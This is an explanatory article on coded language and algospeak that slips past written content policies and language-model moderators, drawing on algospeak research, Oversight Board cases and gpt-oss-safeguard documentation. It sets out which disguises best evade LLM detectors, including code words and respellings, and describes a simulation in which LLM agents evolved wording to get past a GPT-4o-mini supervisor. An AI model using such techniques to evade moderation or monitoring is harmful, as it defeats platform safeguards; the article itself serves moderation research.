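# Coded Language and Algospeak That Evade the Wording of Content Policies

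## What is coded language, and how does it fall outside a written content policy?

A content policy is a platform's written rules about which posts it allows and which it forbids. These policies usually have layers. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes a hierarchy with broad principles for the whole platform at the top, then narrower policies for particular products, then the detailed guidelines that reviewers use.

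Coded language is wording whose intended meaning differs from its surface form. Readers understand it because they know the code or can infer it. People write "unalive" for "kill", "corn" for "porn" and "accountant" for "sex worker", three of the terms that Fillies and Paschke (2024) sorted into classes in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) treats euphemism, deliberate obfuscation and slang meant to evade moderation as one family, because writers use the same devices to hide a meaning whether they want to be polite, signal membership of a group or get past a filter.

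Algospeak is coded language that people write for other people to understand while it escapes automated moderation. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, contrast it with a cipher, which keeps human outsiders from reading a message, whereas algospeak is meant to be understood by as many people as possible. On their account, a code that most readers can no longer follow is no longer algospeak but something more private. Users may also want to manage how widely a platform shows their posts, according to *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026), a study of TikTok. Firoozfar and colleagues note that users can replace a codeword once it becomes recognisable, so the vocabulary keeps changing.

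Drug sellers, harassers and people spreading health falsehoods write in code, but so do many people who mean no harm. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) found that creators used it to avoid penalties they considered unjust, on subjects that were benign but seemed unwelcome on the platform. Sex educators do the same. In the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation*, a journalist at the German broadcaster DW says that its videos on drug policy or extremism are sometimes flagged almost immediately, and that her team now puts symbols and numbers into sensitive words. Support communities have similar reasons for caution, because people quitting a drug need to talk about it. Coded language is therefore weak evidence that a post breaks a rule.

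The automated systems that these writers try to evade have changed. Early filters matched keywords, and a single altered letter could defeat them. Later, annotators labelled posts according to the guidelines and engineers trained a classifier on the labels, so the classifier received the policy only through those labels. Many platforms now use a policy-conditioned moderator, a language model that receives the policy text with each post and judges the post against it. The platform can change the rules by editing the text, without retraining the model. The drawback, according to Palla and colleagues, is that the wording now has to express the policy's full intent, whereas a large body of labelled examples used to compensate for individual mistakes and gaps in the guidelines.

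### One post, three outcomes

Suppose a platform's policy has one sentence on drugs: "Posts that name an illegal drug and offer it for sale are not allowed." A user posts: "❄️ in town till Sunday, message for menu."

A buyer reads the snowflake as cocaine, the menu as a price list and the rest as a delivery window. "Snow" has long been a street name for cocaine, and Zohar's guide to emoji in drug slang explains that the snowflake emoji takes its drug meaning from that name, though it may simply refer to winter, weather or holidays. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's chart of such codes, *Emoji Drug Code* (2026), has entries for cocaine, heroin, marijuana and several pills, with a disclaimer that the emoji are common examples from investigations and not a full list. MDLinx's *Decoding the emoji drug code and the #OnePillCanKill initiative* quotes the agency's advice that emojis "on their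 own" should not indicate illegal activity. A ski resort could post "❄️ all weekend, message for rates", which differs from the dealer's advertisement by a few words.

A policy-conditioned moderator may interpret the snowflake as a reference to the weather and clear the post. This is a decoding failure, in which the moderator does not recover what the coded post means. Or it may recognize that the post is probably an offer of cocaine, but clear it because the rule covers posts that name a drug and this one names none. This is a coverage failure, in which the moderator recovers the meaning but clears the post because the policy's wording does not name it. Otherwise, the moderator flags the post, perhaps because it treats the emoji as a name for the drug among people who use the code, or perhaps because it judges the post by the sale rather than by the rule's wording.

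The first two outcomes, decoding failure and coverage failure, look the same from outside because the post stays up in both, but they need different fixes. Fixing a decoding failure takes knowledge or context, such as a current glossary of drug emoji, the account's other posts, or the replies underneath. When Fillies and Paschke tested GPT-4 on isolated algospeak terms, a single example sentence was enough for it to recover nearly all of those it had first got wrong. Fixing a coverage failure requires changing the rule or how strictly the model interprets it. A glossary doesn't help, because the model has already decoded the snowflake.

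A rule can be changed to cover coded language without becoming vague if it specifies the banned act and leaves the vocabulary open. Meta's *Restricted Goods and Services*, the policy that governs drug posts on Facebook and Instagram, bans content that attempts to sell high-risk drugs such as cocaine, and does not require the seller to name the drug. A reviewer who understands the snowflake post can therefore identify it as a violation, but the wording does not help a model that interprets the post as being about weather.

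Coverage failures predate language models and also occur with human reviewers. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of President Biden, looped so that he appeared to touch his adult granddaughter's chest inappropriately. The reviewers knew what the clip insinuated, but Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only video that was made with AI and showed people saying words they had not said. The clip met neither condition. In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, left the clip up but recommended that the company extend the rule to video showing people doing things they never did, and to every method of editing. The board also thought the loop too obvious to mislead an average viewer, so a wider rule might still have spared this clip. Still, the board faulted the rule. On that view, a reviewer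 who clears a post outside the rule's wording has done the job correctly, and "failure" describes the policy and its enforcement taken together.

A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a moderator failed to understand a coded post or understood it but judged that the policy's wording didn't cover it. Suppose two moderators each catch 60 of 100 coded drug offers. The first misses 35 because it takes them for harmless chat and 5 because they name no drug. The second misses 5 for the first reason and 35 for the second. A perfect glossary could raise the first moderator's score to at most 95 per cent and the second's to at most 65. Even 95 is optimistic, because the first moderator may decode a post and still judge that the policy doesn't cover it. Once it learns that the snowflake means cocaine, it still has to decide whether the snowflake "names" a drug.

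Telling a failure to decode coded language from a gap in a policy's coverage requires asking a model what a statement means as well as whether it breaks the rules. Fillies and colleagues asked seven language models to restore the altered words in false statements about COVID-19 and, separately, to judge whether each statement was misinformation. The second prompt relied on the models' general knowledge and included no written rule. The tests can therefore show where decoding fails, but not where a policy's wording fails to cover a statement.

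### Literal and purposive reading

Because the drug sentence uses the word "name", whether the moderator removes the snowflake post depends on how it reads the rule. A literal reading applies a rule only to what its words state. The drug sentence requires both a named drug and an offer, and the post names no drug, so it doesn't violate the rule on this reading. A purposive reading applies a rule to everything its evident aim covers, even what the words do not mention. The drug sentence is meant to keep drug sales off the platform, and the post is a drug sale, so on this reading the moderator removes it.

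A purposive reading can also keep posts up. A news account that quotes a dealer's advertisement word for word, including the drug and price, arguably matches the drug sentence as written, though its drafters would not have wanted the report removed. Meta's "spirit of the policy" allowance permits content when a strict reading of a rule produces a result at odds with the rule's aim. The Oversight Board's *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023) concerns one such allowance. In April 2022, when Sri Lanka had run out of foreign currency and its hospitals were running short of medicines, a medical trade union's Facebook page asked people to donate drugs. Meta's rules prohibited posts asking for pharmaceutical drugs. The board agreed that the post broke those rules but should stay up, because the policy's stated aim was to encourage safety and the shortage was the greater danger.

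Meta's current policy has an exception for attempts to donate or gift prescription drugs during a crisis, so its wording now covers part of what once needed a purposive reading. However, the board had classed the Sri Lankan union's post as asking for drugs. The clause on asking has an exception for discussion of affordability, accessibility or efficacy, but none for a crisis. On a strict reading, the post could still break the rule, because the new exception does not cover requests.

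One reason platforms write exact rules is to keep reviewers consistent. A sentence such as "do not use this service to trade in drugs" would cover the snowflake and every code that replaces it, but with only that broad aim to guide them, one reviewer would remove a song lyric about cocaine and the next would leave it. Palla and colleagues describe turning a broad aim into specific rules as the step that lets many people and systems enforce it alike. Annotators disagree about particular posts even with detailed guidelines. Meta's handling of its allowance fits this concern. Ordinary reviewers cannot decide that the spirit of a rule outweighs its letter; an internal team must issue the allowance, which reviewers then apply to every post that meets its criteria. The Sri Lankan allowance began as a two-week measure, but repeated renewals extended it until November 2022.

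The other reason is fair notice. People can follow a rule only if they can find out what it forbids, and they can contest a removal only by pointing to the rule's wording. The Oversight Board approved the Sri Lankan outcome but objected to how Meta reached it. The published rules did not mention the allowance, users could not know it existed, and there appeared to be no clear criteria for starting or ending one. The board found secret, discretionary exemptions incompatible with Meta's human rights responsibilities.

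That complaint concerned an exception in the user's favour. Using purposive reading against the user, to remove a post that the rule's words do not cover, undermines notice more, because it penalises someone who may have read the rule and kept to it. The dealer deserves little sympathy, since choosing a snowflake over the word "cocaine" suggests knowledge of what the platform forbids. The risk is to people whose posts resemble the dealer's. Meta's *Our Approach to Illicit Drugs and Supporting Communities*, updated in October 2024, acknowledges that overly broad enforcement can cut people off from local recovery resources and catch harmless accounts that use related terms. It also says that, for illicit drugs, the company prefers to err towards removing more content and to restore what it took down by mistake.

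### Recall and precision

Recall and precision quantify that preference. Recall is the share of real violations that the moderator flags, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are real violations. Suppose that 1,000 posts contain a snowflake and 50 of them are drug offers. A moderator flags 40 posts, of which 30 are drug offers and 10 are harmless posts about skiing or the weather. Its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent, and its precision is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 posts that it judged correctly, is 97 per cent, only slightly above the 95 per cent that a moderator would get by flagging nothing.

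A change that raises recall often lowers precision. Firoozfar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to mark the coded passages in social media posts. Adding their description of coding devices to the prompt raised recall from 48 to 62 per cent but lowered precision from 79 to 71 per cent. Their task was to find coded wording, whether or not it broke a rule, but moderation involves the same trade-off. A moderator that becomes readier to treat a snowflake as code is also likely to flag more harmless posts from ski resorts.

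Both measures also depend on what counts as a real violation. Every test needs a reference label for each post, which is the verdict the testers treat as correct, and someone has to decide whether to base that label on the policy's wording or its aim. Under the wording, the snowflake post is not a violation, so clearing it does not lower a moderator's recall, but under the aim, clearing it counts as a miss.

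## What forms does the rewriting take, and how far can it go before readers lose the meaning?

Firoozfar and colleagues classify coded language by the operation that hides a meaning and the way a reader recovers it, regardless of the writer's motive or the topic. For example, the misspelling "w33d" and the snowflake emoji both keep a drug's name out of a post. Readers can recognize "w33d" at a glance, but to understand the emoji they have to know that "snow" means cocaine.

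To build their scheme, the researchers took candidate categories from six older classifications and from linguistic theory, then checked them against a pilot sample of 300 posts. They added classes for items that fitted none of these categories, such as ciphers and emoji used as instructions to alter the neighbouring letters. They stopped when a fresh sample of 300 posts required no new classes. The final scheme has 11 classes, divided into 33 narrower mechanisms.

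Two annotators then marked 1,737 coded expressions in 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The last column of the table gives the number in each class. The researchers had deliberately included many posts with likely coded terms, so the counts apply only to their sample, not to either platform as a whole.

| Class | Example | What a reader needs to undo it | Expressions found |
|---|---|---|---|
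| Orthographic transformation | "w33d" for "weed" | Spelling: which digits and symbols look like which letters | 228 |
| Phonetic substitution | "not see" for "Nazi" | Sound: the phrase makes sense when spoken | 365 |
| Formal compression | "DV" for "domestic violence" | A learned abbreviation, and context to pick the right one | 382 |
| Formal encoding systems | "ex-say" for "sex", in Pig Latin | The rule, and some reason to suspect that there is one | 138 |
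| Conventional sign reassignment | "420" for cannabis | A learned convention | 194 |
| Morpho-lexical encoding | "covidiot", from "COVID" and "idiot" | A sense of how English builds words | 68 |
| Referential alias encoding | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | A cultural reference | 32 |
| Semantic circumlocution | "passed away" for "died" | Inference from context, or a familiar euphemism | 176 |
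| Metaphorical and metonymic encoding | "snow" for cocaine | A likeness or association, often backed by convention | 50 |
| Pictorial and symbolic encoding | "deew" with a left-arrow emoji, for "weed" | What the picture shows, what it is called or, here, what it tells the reader to do | 91 |
| Cross-linguistic transformation | "muerte" for "death" | Another language or script | 13 |

The annotators agreed closely on whether a post contained coded language, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed somewhat less closely on the class of code, scoring 0.79. Some disagreement about class is likely because the classes overlap by design, and 257 expressions, about 15 per cent, combined two or more.

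Writers can produce a new code by combining familiar operations. For example, "161" stands for Anti-Fascist Action. The writer shortens the name to its initials, AFA, and then replaces each letter with its position in the alphabet. A reader has to reverse both steps, and someone who converts the digits without knowing the initials ends up with three meaningless letters. The snowflake in the drug post also takes two steps, a picture and then a metaphor.

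### Forms that hide the meaning and forms that avoid the wording

Firoozfar and colleagues did not judge posts against a written rule, so one has to infer which of their classes lead to decoding failures and which to coverage failures. The classes most likely to cause decoding failures are those whose surface form gives no hint of the hidden meaning. "Accountant" is an ordinary, correctly spelled word, and only readers who have met the convention know that it can mean a sex worker. "Keep yourself safe" is even harder to decode because it sounds kind but shares its initials with a phrase that urges suicide. New metaphors, new aliases and most emoji codes are hard to decode for the same reason.

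Ciphers also cause decoding failures, but for a different reason. ROT13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, makes a word look like a typing error. A language model that has learned the rule may still fail to detect that the word is encoded.

Circumlocution is the clearest source of coverage failures. Firoozfar and colleagues, for example, cite a phrase that describes heroin as the thing you inject. The meaning is easy to work out, but the rule in the snowflake example requires the drug to be named, and this phrase doesn't name it. Common euphemisms and well-known aliases raise the same problem. If a rule protected people "mentioned by name" from insults, a strict reader could clear an insult to "the bald billionaire".

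Familiar misspellings, sound-alikes and abbreviations are fairly easy to understand and to connect to the banned word. Most people would accept that "w33d" names a drug, so only an unusually literal moderator would decide that a drug policy doesn't cover it. Blends such as "covidiot" are just as easy to understand, but a list of banned insults might not include them.

How well known a code is matters at least as much as its class. "420" has no visible link to cannabis, but it has been used for so long that a language model will almost certainly recognize it. The model couldn't interpret a new number with the same meaning without an explanation.

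### More alteration costs readers as well as detectors

A writer could use a cipher to be certain of evading a moderator, but few readers would understand it. Fillies and colleagues model this dilemma, starting from the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation as a joint activity in which people rely on shared knowledge. In algospeak, the human reader is the addressee and the moderation system is a bystander that must not detect the meaning. They propose that the more a message is altered, the fewer readers understand it and the fewer detectors classify it correctly.

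They expect both declines to follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays nearly flat at first, drops steeply and then levels off. For readers, the curve is

U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

where d is the amount of alteration and U is the share of readers who still understand. β is the amount at which that share falls to one half, and α sets how steep the fall is. Detection has a curve of its own, with its own halfway point. Fillies and colleagues call the readers' halfway point, taken over a whole population, the Majority Understandable Modulation. It depends on the audience. People who share slang, jokes and a history of talking to each other can tolerate more alteration, which moves β to the right.

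A writer who wants readers to understand a post and the detector to miss it will look for the amount of alteration that maximises U(d) × (1 − D(d)), where D is the chance of detection. Suppose half of readers understand a post with four altered words and the detector catches half of posts with two, with α at 1.5 for both. With three altered words, 82 per cent of readers understand and 82 per cent of posts escape detection, for a product of 0.67. With five, almost every post escapes, but only 18 per cent of readers understand, and the product drops to 0.18. If the two halfway points are swapped, so that readers' is two words and the detector's is four, the highest possible product is 0.03.

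Algospeak can therefore work only if the detector reaches its halfway point with less alteration than readers do. The writer then has a range of alterations to choose from. If readers reach theirs first, any post altered enough to escape detection will baffle most of its intended readers.

### Testing the trade-off with language models

To estimate the curves, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long, and confirmed that GPT-4o classified all of them as misinformation. GPT-4o then identified the six words in each statement that had contributed most to its classification. A researcher replaced these words in order of importance, producing five levels of alteration from about 10 to about 50 per cent of the statement, with each level adding roughly one altered word. Repeating this for seven strategies gave 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 altered statements.

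In the detection task, each of the seven models classified every statement three times, and the majority result counted. In the understanding task, an answer counted as correct only if the restored words were at least 95 per cent similar to the originals.

The researchers give the most detailed results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The table shows how many words had to be altered before half of the statements escaped detection, and how many before word recovery fell below half.

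| Strategy | Detection falls to half | Word recovery falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Respelling into another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Sound-alike spelling | 5.2 | Not within five levels |
| Misspelling into a non-word | Not within five levels | Not within five levels |

Code words were the most effective disguise. About 2.7 of them defeated detection in half the cases, compared with 4.4 paraphrased words. At the fourth level, 80 per cent of the statements with code words escaped detection. Misspellings hardly worked; even at the fifth level, GPT-4o-mini flagged over 80 per cent of the misspelled statements. Fillies and colleagues attribute this to the models recognising common substitutions, such as "@" for "a" and "3" for "e". The figure of 5.2 for sound-alike words is an extrapolation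 just beyond the range they tested.

This is the opposite of what happens with keyword filters. Misspellings are easy to write and read, but these results suggest they give little protection from a language model. Code words protect better, but readers have to know what they mean.

An appendix table in the same paper puts GPT-4o-mini's halfway point for detection at 3.7 code words instead of 2.7. By either figure, it took more code words to reach that point than the other six models, which reached it at between 1.7 and 2.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, both newer than GPT-4o-mini, reached it soonest. They did better with emoji, where detection didn't fall below half at any level for either model.

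### Flagging a statement without recovering its words

GPT-4o-mini failed to recover the original words behind code words long before it stopped flagging the statements that contained them. When a statement had one code word, the model recovered the original in only about 40 per cent of cases, yet it kept flagging most statements until nearly three words had changed. In between, it often classified a statement correctly without identifying what the altered words stood for. With code words, the other six models also lost the ability to recover the originals before they lost the ability to detect the statements.

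The unaltered words probably explain much of this. One test statement claims that wearing a mask deprives the brain of oxygen and kills you. If a code word replaces "brain", the statement still mentions the mask, the oxygen and the death, so a model can identify the claim as false without recovering the missing word. The other words in the snowflake post reveal much less, since they could equally describe a ski resort, and the emoji provides most of the evidence. The gap between detection and word recovery may therefore be narrower for drug offers than it was for health misinformation.

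Fillies and colleagues conclude that detection and recovery rely on partly separate signals, and they suggest that a model can flag text because it looks odd. One piece of their evidence is weak. They describe emoji statements as reliably detected because six of the seven models showed a significant trend, but the trend was that detection fell as emoji were added. The gap between the halfway points is better evidence. If models do flag text for looking odd, that is worrying because harmless coded posts look odd too.

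Sometimes detection failed before word recovery did. When the researcher respelled words into other real words, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast all missed the misinformation in half the cases at between 3.0 and 3.7 altered words, but their word recovery never fell below half. The models could usually restore the words when asked to, but still cleared many of the statements when asked only whether they were misinformation. The request to restore words reveals that there is something to decode, and a moderator judging an ordinary post gets no such hint. These respellings would suit an evader if human readers could recover the words as well as the models did.

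The experiment had no human readers, so the main uncertainty is whether people would lose the meaning as quickly as the model did. If they did, a halfway point of 0.85 code words would mean that most people stop understanding at the first one, which is hard to reconcile with how widely people use such terms. A user who sees "accountant" in this sense every week has learned it from dozens of posts, whereas the model had to guess from one sentence. In Fillies and colleagues' own model, the user has more common ground and a β further to the right. The task was also stricter than ordinary reading. A person can grasp that a post calls masks deadly without identifying the exact word behind each substitution, but that kind of understanding did not count towards the 95 per cent threshold.

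The substitutions are another reason for doubt, because one researcher made them up for the test and no community had ever used them. No standard emoji depicts oxygen, for instance, so a reader can only guess which one stands for it. In real use, people stop using terms that their friends don't understand, so the codes that last are ones people can follow. GPT-4's success with real terms, once Fillies and Paschke gave it an example sentence, also suggests that established codes are easier to understand. The new figures probably apply more to newly invented codes than to established ones.

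The detector had no written policy, so its halfway points may not apply to a moderator that has a rule and perhaps a list of known codes. A heavily altered false claim may also stop being a claim, unlike an offer of cocaine, which remains an offer however the seller disguises it. If half the words in the mask statement have been replaced by unrelated objects, a model that answers "not misinformation" has arguably judged the text correctly.

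With those reservations, the general trend looks fairly secure. Across the seven models and seven strategies, detection fell significantly as alteration increased in 42 of 49 combinations, and word recovery did so in 33. The S-shape is less certain because each curve has only six points, including the unaltered statements, and the sigmoid often fitted badly for non-word misspellings and sound-alikes. The halfway points for code words are more trustworthy than the rest because their curves fitted well in the detection task.

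### Why writers replace a code once it is recognised

A code is useful only while readers know it and moderators do not. When a platform adds the term to a glossary, detection recovers, and the writer must either risk removal or find a new term. A new term is safer, but it reaches fewer readers until enough people have learned it. In the sigmoid model, the platform's discovery moves the detector's halfway point to the right, and a replacement moves both the detector's and, temporarily, the readers' halfway points to the left.

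Linguists describe a similar cycle in polite speech, called the euphemism treadmill, in which a gentle word gradually takes on the unpleasantness of what it refers to and speakers look for another. Firoozfar and colleagues relate the turnover of codewords to this cycle. But an algospeak term wears out because moderators understand it, rather than because everyone understands it too well, as happens with a euphemism.

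Writers are often guessing what moderators recognise, although this account assumes that they know. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots, from 96 YouTube channels. Of those channels, 73 also operate on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Zhao counted only the replacement of Chinese characters with letters from pinyin, the romanised spelling of Chinese, as when 精灵 (*jing ling*, "elf") becomes 精L. The totals exclude emoji and paraphrases, so they understate how much coded language the captions contained.

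A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o generated candidate terms, which Zhao checked by hand to produce a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. About 80 per cent of the channels altered words at least once, but only 15 per cent of the videos contained an alteration. Words about killing had the highest rate, but creators still altered them in only 5.5 per cent of their appearances. The rate was 4.3 per cent for words about poison and drugs and 3.5 per cent for words about weapons.

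Some of the altered words were harmless. Creators disguised terms such as "first" and "most" about 10,000 times, more often than any other group of words except those about killing and death. Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and Douyin warns merchants about them, but a film summary is not normally an advertisement. Douyin's vice-president Liang Li has said that the restrictions apply only to e-commerce and that some of the supposed bans are rumours, but creators kept disguising the words. Zhao concludes that algospeak reflects what users believe about moderation rather than what platforms remove, and attributes the difference partly to a lack of trust.

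The commercial services that creators use to check for sensitive terms before posting don't explain which words they alter either. Zhao restored the original words in a 5 per cent sample of the captions and ran it through two of these services. Together they flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, along with thousands that creators had left alone. Zhao notes that the services may flag too much in order to look useful, so their results are a rough guide to what creators fear and a less reliable one to what Douyin removes.

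This evidence fits poorly with the idea that recognition of a coded term leads users to replace it. Douyin published a list of discouraged algospeak in 2022 and says it can moderate sensitive words even when users alter them, yet the alterations continued. Zhao found no consistent change over time in how often creators altered words on the main topics. The study doesn't show turnover, but it doesn't rule it out either, because most of the YouTube channels dated from 2024 or later, and one term could replace another within a topic without changing the topic's overall rate of alteration.

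Pinyin substitution, the device that Zhao counted, may also be unusually durable. Creators can apply it to any word, so it doesn't depend on whether a single codeword stays usable. It also takes viewers little effort to follow, because the narrator says the original word while the altered one is on screen. This lets them understand captions that would be hard to read without the sound.

*Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail how a flag leads to new wording. Two language-model agents acted as the buyer and seller of a pet on a platform that prohibited such deals. The buyer had to convey the animal and the currency, and the seller had to convey the time and place. A supervisor checked every exchange with a keyword filter and then with GPT-4o-mini, which judged the text against the platform's rules. A violation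 ended the conversation.

After each failure, the agents reviewed a log of past violations and drafted new ways to avoid them. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, favoured strategies that had worked before and sometimes merged two. The agents kept a separate set of strategies for clarity, which they revised after comparing what each had understood. They were in effect seeking the balance between evasion and clarity that Fillies and colleagues describe. The agents called a parrot a "tropical chatterbird" and Japanese yen "Rising Sun coins".

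Cai and colleagues ran each set-up 15 times, for 50 rounds each time. As the rounds went on, the agents generally conveyed more of the details correctly and talked for longer before the supervisor stopped them. Progress was uneven, and the study included no significance tests. Because an interrupted conversation scored zero for accuracy, fewer interruptions would have raised the accuracy score even if the agents had become no better at conveying the details.

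In a harder version, the agents had to pass each other four-digit passwords under a ban on anything to do with numbers. They learned to keep the conversation going, but accuracy stayed low. A writer can hint at a parrot through its colours, voice and mimicry, but a digit has few such associations. How far a writer can depart from the plain word seems to depend partly on what the word refers to.

Unlike the COVID-19 experiment, Cai and colleagues' study included human readers. Forty people rated successful dialogues on a five-point scale, and the averages were 3.4 or higher on most measures, including how easily the hidden message came across. However, the raters knew that the dialogues came from a moderated setting, and they rated how clear the message seemed without having to show that they understood it. They tended to rate the password dialogues as better at avoiding detection than the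 pet deals. Cai and colleagues suspect that phrases like "tropical chatterbird" seemed forced to readers.

The simulation captures only part of the turnover in wording on a real platform. Its agents relied mainly on analogies and hints and seldom invented true codewords. They also talked in pairs, so no term had to spread through a community. The supervisor used the same model throughout and did not learn, so the agents abandoned a wording because it had just been caught, never because a moderator had gradually learned to recognize a term that used to work.

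## How does a language model apply a written policy to a post?

In Cai and colleagues' simulation, GPT-4o-mini judged each exchange against the platform's rules. A platform that moderates real posts this way must choose how to present the policy, whether to have the model reason before answering, and how certain a verdict must be before it removes a post. Each choice can affect whether a coded post stays up.

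### From prompt to verdict

The platform's software first builds a prompt from an instruction, the policy and the post. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the May 2026 documentation for a small moderation model, gives a simple example. The instruction is to decide whether the content meets the criteria for any of the policy's labels, and to answer "1" if it does and "0" if it doesn't. The policy and the post follow under separate headings. For the snowflake advertisement, the prompt would contain this instruction, the one-sentence drug rule and the post. It would include information about the account or the replies only if the platform added it.

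Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. A moderation model built for speed gives its verdict immediately as a single token. Others write out their reasoning first, so the verdict depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. For the snowflake post, a reasoning model could write that the emoji may mean cocaine and then work through whether an emoji "names" a drug.

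Reasoning doesn't always produce better verdicts. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) tested a small NVIDIA model that can apply custom policies with or without reasoning. Its average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.85 on these policies in both modes.

When the model answers directly, the platform can use the probability of "1" as a confidence score and compare it with a threshold. If the snowflake post scores 0.35, it stays up with a threshold of 0.5 and comes down with a threshold of 0.3, even though the model's interpretation of the post and the rule is the same. The platform also can't tell from the score why there is doubt. A score of 0.35 could mean that the post is probably about the weather, or that it is clearly about cocaine but may not "name" it. Thresholds don't transfer between models. Zentropi warns that its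 new model gives more extreme probabilities than its predecessor, so platforms must recalibrate.

Some systems reason about a post only when their confidence in a first label is low. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a hybrid mode in which the model first labels the content safe or unsafe, stops if its confidence is high, and otherwise reasons further. This saves computation, but the model could label a well-disguised post safe with high confidence and skip the reasoning that might have decoded it.

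### Models with built-in categories

Some guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, learn a fixed set of harm categories in training. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) lists 14 categories for Llama Guard. An operator can exempt a category, but must retrain the model to change the structure of the list.

The prompt alone doesn't always show which kind of model is in use, because Llama Guard also accepts a description of harm categories as input. The important difference is whether the model's verdicts change when the policy text does. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using posts from the social network Bluesky that they labelled themselves. On a random sample of posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model Meta built it from. Giving Llama Guard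 Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

A model whose decisions depend little on the policy's wording is unlikely to clear a post because of a gap in it. Llama Guard might flag the snowflake post as a drug offer even though the rule requires the seller to name the drug. But the platform can't correct the model's errors by editing the policy. In Zentropi's tests on drug content, Llama Guard 4 found 90 per cent of the violations, but only 39 per cent of the posts it flagged were violations. On violent content, ShieldGemma found about 5 per cent of the violations.

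Models designed to accept a policy can have the same weakness. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that image moderation models often recognise risky content but don't reliably change their verdict when the rule changes.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two reasoning models that anyone can download and run with their own policy. According to OpenAI, the larger has 117 billion parameters and the smaller 21 billion. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) traces the models' approach to Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that the company trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

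OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the open-source safety group ROOST, recommends dividing the policy prompt into four parts:

- **Instruction:** what the model must do and how it must answer.
- **Definitions:** short explanations of the key terms. A drug policy could explain here what it means to "name" a drug.
- **Criteria:** what violates the policy and what doesn't.
- **Examples:** four to six short cases close to the boundary, with their labels. The dealer's snowflake post and the ski resort's would make a useful pair.

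The guide says the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that early testing suggests 400 to 600 tokens is best. In English, 600 tokens is roughly 450 words. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. The guide suggests compressing each category of a long policy to between 300 and 600 tokens.

Shortening a policy can remove text that the model needs. Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models different amounts of Bluesky's policy. With only the names and descriptions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. Adding the rationale, which sets out the principles behind the rules, also helped, though less consistently. A model needs some indication of a rule's purpose to interpret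 the rule accordingly, though a platform trying to save space might cut the rationale first. The study didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, so its results don't directly contradict OpenAI's advice on length.

The operator also chooses the form of the answer. The model can return only a 0 or 1, add the category of the violation, or give a short rationale with the numbers of the rules that apply. OpenAI says in its guide that asking for a rationale makes the model reason more carefully, but gives no figures to support this.

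Requiring the model to cite a rule number probably encourages it to read the policy literally. To flag the snowflake post under the drug rule, the model has to treat the emoji as the name of a drug. The guide's advice to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually" also favours exact wording. One sample policy allows the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but forbids it when the writer adds that the purpose is to try a dangerous challenge. A writer who expects moderation would leave that purpose out.

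Other parts of the design allow for inference. The guide lists catching coded and indirect violations among the purposes of a well-structured policy prompt, and the model can use its reasoning to connect an emoji with a rule. The guide recommends sending ambiguous posts to a human reviewer. However, the reasoning is not always a reliable account of how the model applied the policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied.

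### What 46.3 per cent means

In OpenAI's internal evaluation, the model received several policies at once and had to judge each text under all of them. A text counted as correct only if every verdict matched the reference label.

| Model | Texts with every verdict correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2% |
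| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the extra training | 32.1% |

The larger model could score 46.3 per cent and still get most of its individual verdicts right. If errors were independent, a model that was right 95 per cent of the time on each of 15 policies would get all 15 right for 46 per cent of texts. With three policies, 77 per cent accuracy on each would give the same result. OpenAI doesn't state the number of policies, so the score can't be converted into an accuracy per policy. The score is more useful for comparing models, and the extra training clearly helped on this test.

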